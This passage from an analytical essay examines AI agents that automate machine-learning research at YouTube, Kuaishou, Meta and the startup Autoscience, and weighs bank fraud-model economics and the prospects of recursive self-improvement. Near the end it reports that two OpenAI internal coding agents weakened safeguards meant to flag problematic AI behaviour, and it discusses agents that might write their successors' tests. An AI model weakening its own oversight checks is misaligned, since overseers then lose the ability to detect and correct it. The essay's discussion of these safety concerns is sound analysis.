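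The changes increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%, and Kuaishou values them at more than 100 million yuan a year (roughly $14 million). The yearly figure is a projection from a short period, and users sometimes respond to a change just because it is new. Kuaishou also makes money from the extra time whether or not users are glad they spent it. Still, even a quarter of that revenue would cover the cost of many failed experiments.

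### Meta's advertising models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) reported that its Ranking Engineer Agent had "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six advertising models. Meta didn't define accuracy, and a literal doubling is hard to believe, because a model that is already right more than half the time can't double its accuracy. Perhaps the agent doubled the improvement that earlier methods had produced, which would be a much smaller gain.

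A paper from September makes this reading more likely. Many of the people credited with the Ranking Engineer Agent also worked on *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a very similar agent. On one small experimental model, one idea for a new structure reduced the prediction error by 0.44%, and several rounds of such ideas reduced it by 0.58%. Combining them with ideas for more efficient training brought the reduction to 2.56%. The researchers measured these results on past data and report no live trials.

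The agent did best when it took a method that had worked on one of Meta's models and tried it on a similar model that nobody had found time to improve. A bank could benefit in the same way. If its best engineers have spent years on card fraud, some of their methods may also improve a neglected model that detects fraudulent transfers, and an agent could test them all in a few days.

Engineers keep a good deal of control. With the Ranking Engineer Agent, they approve the computing budget before training starts. The agent shuts down during long training runs and resumes when the results are ready. In the later system, an engineer can change or stop the work after every stage.

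KernelEvolve, another part of Meta's project, speeds up models rather than improving their predictions. It writes *kernels*, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Meta reports that one advertising model handled over 60% more requests on the same NVIDIA chips, and that another model trained over 25% faster on Meta's own chips.

Gains in speed are easier to trust than gains in accuracy. KernelEvolve checks that a new kernel gives the same answers as a reference version and then times it, which leaves little room for overfitting. An accuracy gain measured on past data may not hold for future users.

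The table separates the kinds of gain.

| System | Predictions or business results | Speed of the model | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's agents | Up to 0.08% site-wide, in live trials | Training 8 times faster | About 100 experiments a week instead of 1 to 10 |
| Kuaishou's AgentX | 0.561% more time in the app, in live trials | Not reported | 3.7 times the business value of one engineer's work |
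| Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent | "Doubled" accuracy, not defined | Not reported | Three engineers for eight models instead of 16 |
| Meta's A-MLE | 0.44% to 2.56% less error on past data | Training 0.42% faster | "Multiple times" more experiments completed |
| Meta's KernelEvolve | None intended | 60% more requests served; training 25% faster | Hours instead of weeks |

Meta reports a large saving of engineers' time, but it measures this by proposals to launch an improvement, and a proposal may still fail in a live trial. If agents produce five times as many proposals, someone also has to review five times as many. Gao and colleagues found that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals much more often than those prepared without it, though the paper doesn't give the acceptance rates. The reviewers also praised the statistics in the agent's proposals and their record of failed ideas.

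### From a better score to a better product

Even if the bank has done all the checks and is confident that the new fraud model beats the old one on October's payments, several things could still keep its customers from benefiting.

The first is that fraud may have changed since October. Thieves change their methods when the old ones stop working, so a model trained on summer payments may be weaker by the time it goes live in January. The baseline may also have changed. At Meta, engineers sometimes updated a model while an agent was working on it, and the update wiped out the agent's gain. Meta's agent now compares its results with the current version of the model instead of the one it started from, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

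The new model also has to be fast enough for live payments and cost less in computing than it saves. Faster kernels would help because they could allow a larger model to run within the same time limit.

Banks usually have to document a model that makes decisions about customers and have people independent of its developers review it before use. An agent can write the documents and answer questions, but the review still takes people's time. The reviewers may prefer a slightly weaker model if they can explain to a customer why it blocked a payment.

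Then comes the live trial. YouTube can detect a change of 0.05% because it has billions of users, whereas the bank in the example sees 2,000 frauds a month. Suppose it gives the new model to a random half of its cardholders and wants an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 70% to 71% in the share of fraud caught. The number of frauds it needs in each half is about

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 33,000

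where 0.01 is the gain and 2.8 is the standard multiplier for this level of certainty. The trial would take almost three years.

Running the new model alongside the old one, without letting it block payments, is much quicker. Only the frauds on which they disagree then matter, which was one in 20 in the earlier example, so the bank needs

0.05 × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 3,900

frauds, or about two months' worth. It also has to wait some weeks for the last customers to notice and complain.

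In this silent trial, the bank may never learn whether a payment the old model blocked was really fraud, and so whether the new model would have been right to let it through. The bank could find out by approving a small random sample of suspicious payments, but it would have to pay for the frauds among them. The trial also can't show how thieves will respond to the new model, or whether customers will switch to another card when it wrongly blocks their payments.

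Agents shorten only part of this process. Like earlier automated tools, they don't make customers report fraud any sooner. Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, says preparing data and then building and testing a model usually takes up to 12 weeks. Feedzai (2018) was already offering automated model building that it claimed was up to 50 times faster.

### Would it pay?

The answer depends mostly on the size of the bank. Suppose each missed fraud costs $200, and the best of 100 agents truly catches an extra 0.9 percentage points of fraud, as in the earlier example. Engineers and reviewers spend 300 hours checking, documenting and deploying the new model, at $100 an hour. The model costs an extra hundredth of a cent to score each payment. The table compares the bank in the example with one 20 times as large.

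| | Smaller bank | Larger bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted frauds a year | 24,000 | 480,000 |
| Extra frauds caught | 216 | 4,320 |
| Losses avoided in the first year | $43,200 | $864,000 |
| 100 agents for a day | $52,800 | $52,800 |
| Staff time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra cost of running the model | $2,400 | $48,000 |
| Result for the first year | −$42,000 | +$733,200 |

The smaller bank would lose money in the first year and almost break even after two, if the gain lasted that long. With ten agents instead of 100, the gain would fall to about 0.54 points, and the bank would still lose about $12,000 in the first year because its staff would have just as much work to do.

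The larger bank would do well even if the true gain were only a quarter as big. It would probably gain more than 0.9 points, because it has 20 times as many frauds to help it tell good models from lucky ones. Its training runs would cost more because it has more data, but the gain would easily cover the extra cost.

Cowan's estimate is plausible for the larger bank. Each week of delay costs that bank about $16,600 in fraud that the better model would have caught. If agents cut model building from 12 weeks to two, the bank would save about $166,000, a six-figure sum. The smaller bank would save about $8,300.

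These calculations leave out Autoscience's fee, which isn't public, and assume that the agents find a worthwhile improvement. If only one project in three produced one, the larger bank would still gain more than it spent on average, but the smaller bank would lose even more.

### Does a specialist add anything?

A bank can already give its fraud code to a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang et al., 2026) tested how well such agents improve recommendation models. Each agent had 12 hours and one GPU to improve a working model, and the researchers scored its final predictions on hidden data. They tried seven combinations of language model and agent software on six tasks, and the agent beat its starting model in 35 of the 42 cases. The average improvement was 16.1%.

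The improvement was only 3.1% on the three click-prediction tasks. These are the closest to fraud detection, because both use records of past behaviour to estimate how likely someone is to do something. The other three tasks used newer methods that nobody had tuned thoroughly, so there was more room for improvement. But on one of those three tasks, five of the seven combinations made the model worse.

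Most of the gains came from adjusting settings, changing the training procedure and combining several models. The agents rarely invented a better algorithm. When Tian and colleagues gave them ideas from recent research or human experts, the results were 13.35% better than when the agents relied on their own.

This is the best independent support for Autoscience's offer to bring new research into a customer's model. But the agents in the test had no internet access, so they couldn't look up papers. A bank could let its coding agent search the literature and might get much of the same benefit for the price of the extra computing.

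A specialised agent also did best in tests by Gao and colleagues. They asked three versions of an agent to carry out simple tasks on one of Meta's models, such as changing the configuration of a training run. A version with instructions and tools for Meta's advertising models got 68% right, a general machine learning agent got 16%, and a language model without any machine learning tools got 8%. The researchers conclude that an agent's tools and instructions matter more than the language model inside it. But the language model seems to matter too, because when they kept the tools and changed the language model, the weaker ones couldn't run the experiments at all and sometimes invented the identifiers of training jobs.

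The successful version was the one with knowledge of Meta's own systems. Neither an outside supplier nor a general agent would have similar knowledge of a bank's systems on its first day there. The bank's engineers, who know those systems best, could write similar instructions themselves.

The YouTube experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared agents that each tried 70 ideas for a better training procedure, and repeated the test six times. Removing the record of past experiments worsened the agent's results at least as much as replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A bank's record of past experiments is in its own files. The YouTube agents also ran on general Gemini models, and the language model costs were only about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computing for training or the engineers who built the system.

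The need for those engineers is the strongest reason to use a specialist supplier. Google and Meta have hundreds of people who can connect an agent to training systems, protect the scorer and keep long experiments running, but many banks don't. A supplier can build the tools for this work once and reuse them for every customer, along with any lessons that customers let it share.

Specialists also argue that their methods are better. Thesis, a startup with similar ambitions, claims that "agents will get you far, but not far enough" and that its own mix of older and newer methods reached the top of MLE-bench after a month's work and $10,000 of computing. It gives no results from customers. Cowan's goal of specialised models resembles Meta's approach with KernelEvolve, which is to train smaller models on records of past sessions to make the system cheaper to run. That works well when a computer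 can measure success in minutes, but a supplier would collect such records much more slowly for fraud models, where a reliable result can take months.

Specially trained models also have to stay ahead of general ones, which improve every few months. Brilliantov and colleagues' simple agent beat more elaborate systems once it had a strong language model, which suggests that staying ahead will be difficult.

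A large bank with its own machine learning team should therefore try a general agent first. If it then considers Autoscience, it can give both the same data and computing power, and test them on a month of payments that neither has seen. Autoscience would have to catch enough fraud beyond what the general agent catches to cover its fee. For a bank without such a team, it is fairer to compare Autoscience's fee with the cost of hiring one, and Autoscience has a better chance of being worth it.

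## Could these agents come to improve themselves?

Cowan hopes so. According to Buntz, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve the methods or models used to make their successors, has been a goal of Autoscience since it began. In March 2026, Cowan said that having the system improve its own training process was "certainly on our roadmap". Autoscience has not since announced that it has done this. Cowan also said the company's tool was useful "to us in training our own" models, so staff were probably already using it for some of that work.

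Much larger companies have the same goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI systems building AI systems was the biggest thing to watch. A month later, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to debug its training and manage its deployment.

Cowan also wants to build models that specialise in making other models, and to "compress a decade of machine learning research into months", as he put it to SiliconANGLE. If that means six months, research would have to go 20 times as fast as it does now. The agents are unlikely to reach that speed unless they improve.

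### What would the agents be improving?

Improving a bank's fraud model is very different from improving the agent that works on it, though Semafor described autonomous labs as "using AI to improve AI".

Mira's work for the bank is a *customer loop*. The agents improve the fraud model, and next month they start from the improved version. This doesn't make them better at research, except through their records of which ideas worked, because a fraud model can't read papers or write code.

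In a *software loop*, agents improve the program around the language model, including its instructions, tools, memory and search policy. Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code. This doubled its performance on software engineering tasks, according to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social media posts.

In a *language model loop*, agents improve the training of the language model they run on, then use the new model to look for further improvements. This loop has the most potential, because most of an agent's skill comes from its language model.

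Agents can already do parts of this on a small scale. A presentation at the AI Engineer conference (2026) gives results from a company called Recursive. Several dozen people, with the help of hundreds of agents, had already improved nanochat, a small language model project. Recursive's agents made it reach the same quality 1.3 times as fast. In a contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, where people had set 83 records, Recursive's agents cut the best time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

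These results don't amount to agents improving themselves, because the small models are far too weak to power an agent. Agents are also inconsistent at this work. Daniel Vaughan's *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents had four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. They succeeded only sometimes, and the results depended heavily on how much reasoning they could do.

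### Which loops can Autoscience close?

The customer loop is Autoscience's business. Its income could pay for work on the other two loops, but more capable fraud models wouldn't make the agents more capable.

Autoscience can use its agents to improve their own software even if it rents every language model they use, because it owns the program around those models. But progress is hard to measure. The bank can test a change to its fraud model in an hour, while Autoscience has to test a change to an agent by letting the new version do research and seeing what it achieves. A single trial on 30 Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours for each at $22 an hour, would cost $15,840. If the agent won medals in 60% of the competitions, the result could have a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. That much noise would easily hide a real gain of three points, and the company would keep some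 changes that had only scored well by chance.

The gains may not last either. Brilliantov and colleagues' results suggest that a new release from OpenAI or Anthropic could make months of work on the surrounding software unnecessary.

Autoscience's agents could only partly improve the language model that drives them. The company can't change how a supplier trains a rented model, but it can download an open model and fine-tune it, and its job advert suggests it plans to. The agents could then look for better ways to fine-tune that model, and the improved model could drive them.

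However, much of a language model's ability comes from its original training, which costs far more than a startup of this size can afford. If Autoscience spent its whole $14 million on running a hundred agents at $22 an hour each, the money would last only 265 days and leave nothing for training. The fine-tuned model would also have to be better at research than the best model the company could rent, or there would be no reason to use it.

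A cheaper option is to train a small model to choose which experiments to run, and pay to use another company's large model for the coding. Autoscience would then own and improve the model that chooses the experiments. This fits Cowan's aim of specialised models, but the company hasn't disclosed whether it does this.

Autoscience's agents will probably get better even if they don't improve themselves, because the language models they rely on keep improving. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist's papers improved when it used a better language model or more computing power. The researchers measured this with an automated reviewer, though, and such reviewers can score papers too highly. Autoscience's competitors can rent the same models, so this progress gives it no advantage over them.

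### When would the gains compound?

Suppose a company's agents need 12 months to find the improvements for their next version, and each version does research 50% faster than the last. If the second set of improvements takes as much work as the first, the new version finds it in 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the second set takes twice as much work, the new version needs 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months.

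| Work needed for each new version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% more | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |

Progress accelerates only if the agents' speed grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Ideas seem to get harder to find. In Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, a much smaller share of experiments succeeded in a longer run than in a shorter one, though the two runs used different models.

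If each round involved the same amount of work, the rounds would shorten so fast that an unlimited number of them would fit into 36 months. That can't happen in practice because agents can't speed up everything. A person has to decide which results are worth pursuing, and the hardware limits how fast a long training run can finish.

Suppose such tasks take up 20% of the first round, or 2.4 months. However fast the agents become, no round can then take less than 2.4 months. The general formula is Amdahl's law:

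overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original time that agents can't speed up, and *s* is how many times as fast they do the rest. If *h* is 20%, agents that do the rest 100 times as fast make the whole project 4.8 times as fast. Doubling their speed raises this only to 4.9.

To fit ten years of research into six months, Autoscience would have to get *h* below 5%, even if its agents did everything else instantly. That seems very hard for research on large models, where a single training run can last weeks. It is more plausible for small models of the kind a bank uses, which train in an hour.

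The share *h* can fall, because agents can learn to do tasks that people do now and better methods can shorten training. But a hundred agents that think ten times as fast will propose far more experiments, which will have to wait for the same GPUs until the company buys more.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of its own research can be done by agents. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the coding agents that its researchers use every day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

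These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed. The figures overstate the agents' progress if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, but understate it if researchers now trust agents with harder work.

Success also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents do badly will increasingly limit overall progress.

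The 25% figure is also a warning for Mira, because its customers need improved models in live use. But putting a fraud model into service should be much easier than deploying OpenAI's models, which serve enormous numbers of people and run across many chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, shows that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people set the research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

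OpenAI considers these agents an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Is AI research already getting faster?

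Agents could do more work without speeding up progress, for example if researchers learn little from the experiments they run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress itself. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

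METR's researchers estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and they guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

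Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it implies an enormous increase in researchers' productivity. Better language models come partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If each used to provide half the progress and computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) allows for a range of two to three times.

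Finding better methods takes both work by researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model that gives them equal weight:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

Without faster growth in computing, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten times to account for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra argues that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

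The estimate depends heavily on which models METR's researchers compare. When they include models from all developers, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times, and other choices of method give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR report, likewise warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

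OpenAI's November report contains a much lower estimate of how much agents help. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, 60% of the team with agents can do about as much as the whole team without them, so each person achieves about 1.7 times as much. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues. Even so, the survey result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up, unless Anthropic's researchers benefit far more than OpenAI's.

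Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues are more sceptical about what agents can do alone. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to list their main research questions. Agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of language model use to answer those questions and write papers. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

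The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of the language model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also say that some of their group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They included colleagues who disagree with them and published the disagreements.

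The two studies are compatible. METR's researchers measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company whose many expert researchers can provide the judgement that the agents lack. They found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues also expect rapid progress where a computer can check success, such as making models run faster, but they doubt that this will spread to the rest of research. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

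Agents do better when an open problem comes with a clear score. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

For Autoscience, this suggests starting with parts of its system that are easy to score, such as the speed of its code or how well a small model predicts which experiments will work. Full autonomy, Cowan's eventual goal, also requires an agent to recognise when a whole line of research is unproductive, and the evidence that agents can do this is much weaker.

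### Research that nobody has read

Autoscience's system sometimes writes more papers than the staff can read, and Cowan told Buntz that research might soon build on earlier research "that no human has ever read".

If nobody reads a paper written by an agent, an error in it can pass into later work before anyone has had a chance to notice it. People also build on papers they haven't read properly, but at least the author normally knows what was done. If 5% of unread agent papers contain a serious error and a new paper depends on ten of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Audits of papers written by automated systems have found error rates well above 5%.

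This problem is manageable for a fraud model. If the bank tests the finished model on payments that no agent has seen, an error in an unread paper will usually show up as a smaller gain. Autoscience also doesn't have to read every paper. If most of Carl's later work depends on 20 papers out of a thousand, staff can read those 20 and rerun their experiments.

Testing is less reassuring when agents improve the language model that runs them. A fraud-detection model only returns a score, but a language model that runs agents can take actions that nobody thought to test for. The language model may also help write the tests for its successor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

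OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Slowing one project may achieve less than it seems to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing used for training experiments on Astra fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

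In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Others are more enthusiastic. Shengran Hu, who helped create The AI Scientist, considers the possibility of it improving itself "one of the most exciting directions" for the work. Wen and colleagues argue that safety research is short of people, so agents could help make AI safer as well as more capable. That depends on people being able to check the agents' research, which is difficult if they can't keep up with reading it.

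Autoscience itself is unlikely to set off rapid self-improvement, because it has little computing power compared with OpenAI or Anthropic and probably depends partly on other companies' models. But if it starts using its agents to train their own successors, it should keep the old version available and have a person approve each new one. It should also choose the tests itself and keep them where the agents can't change them.
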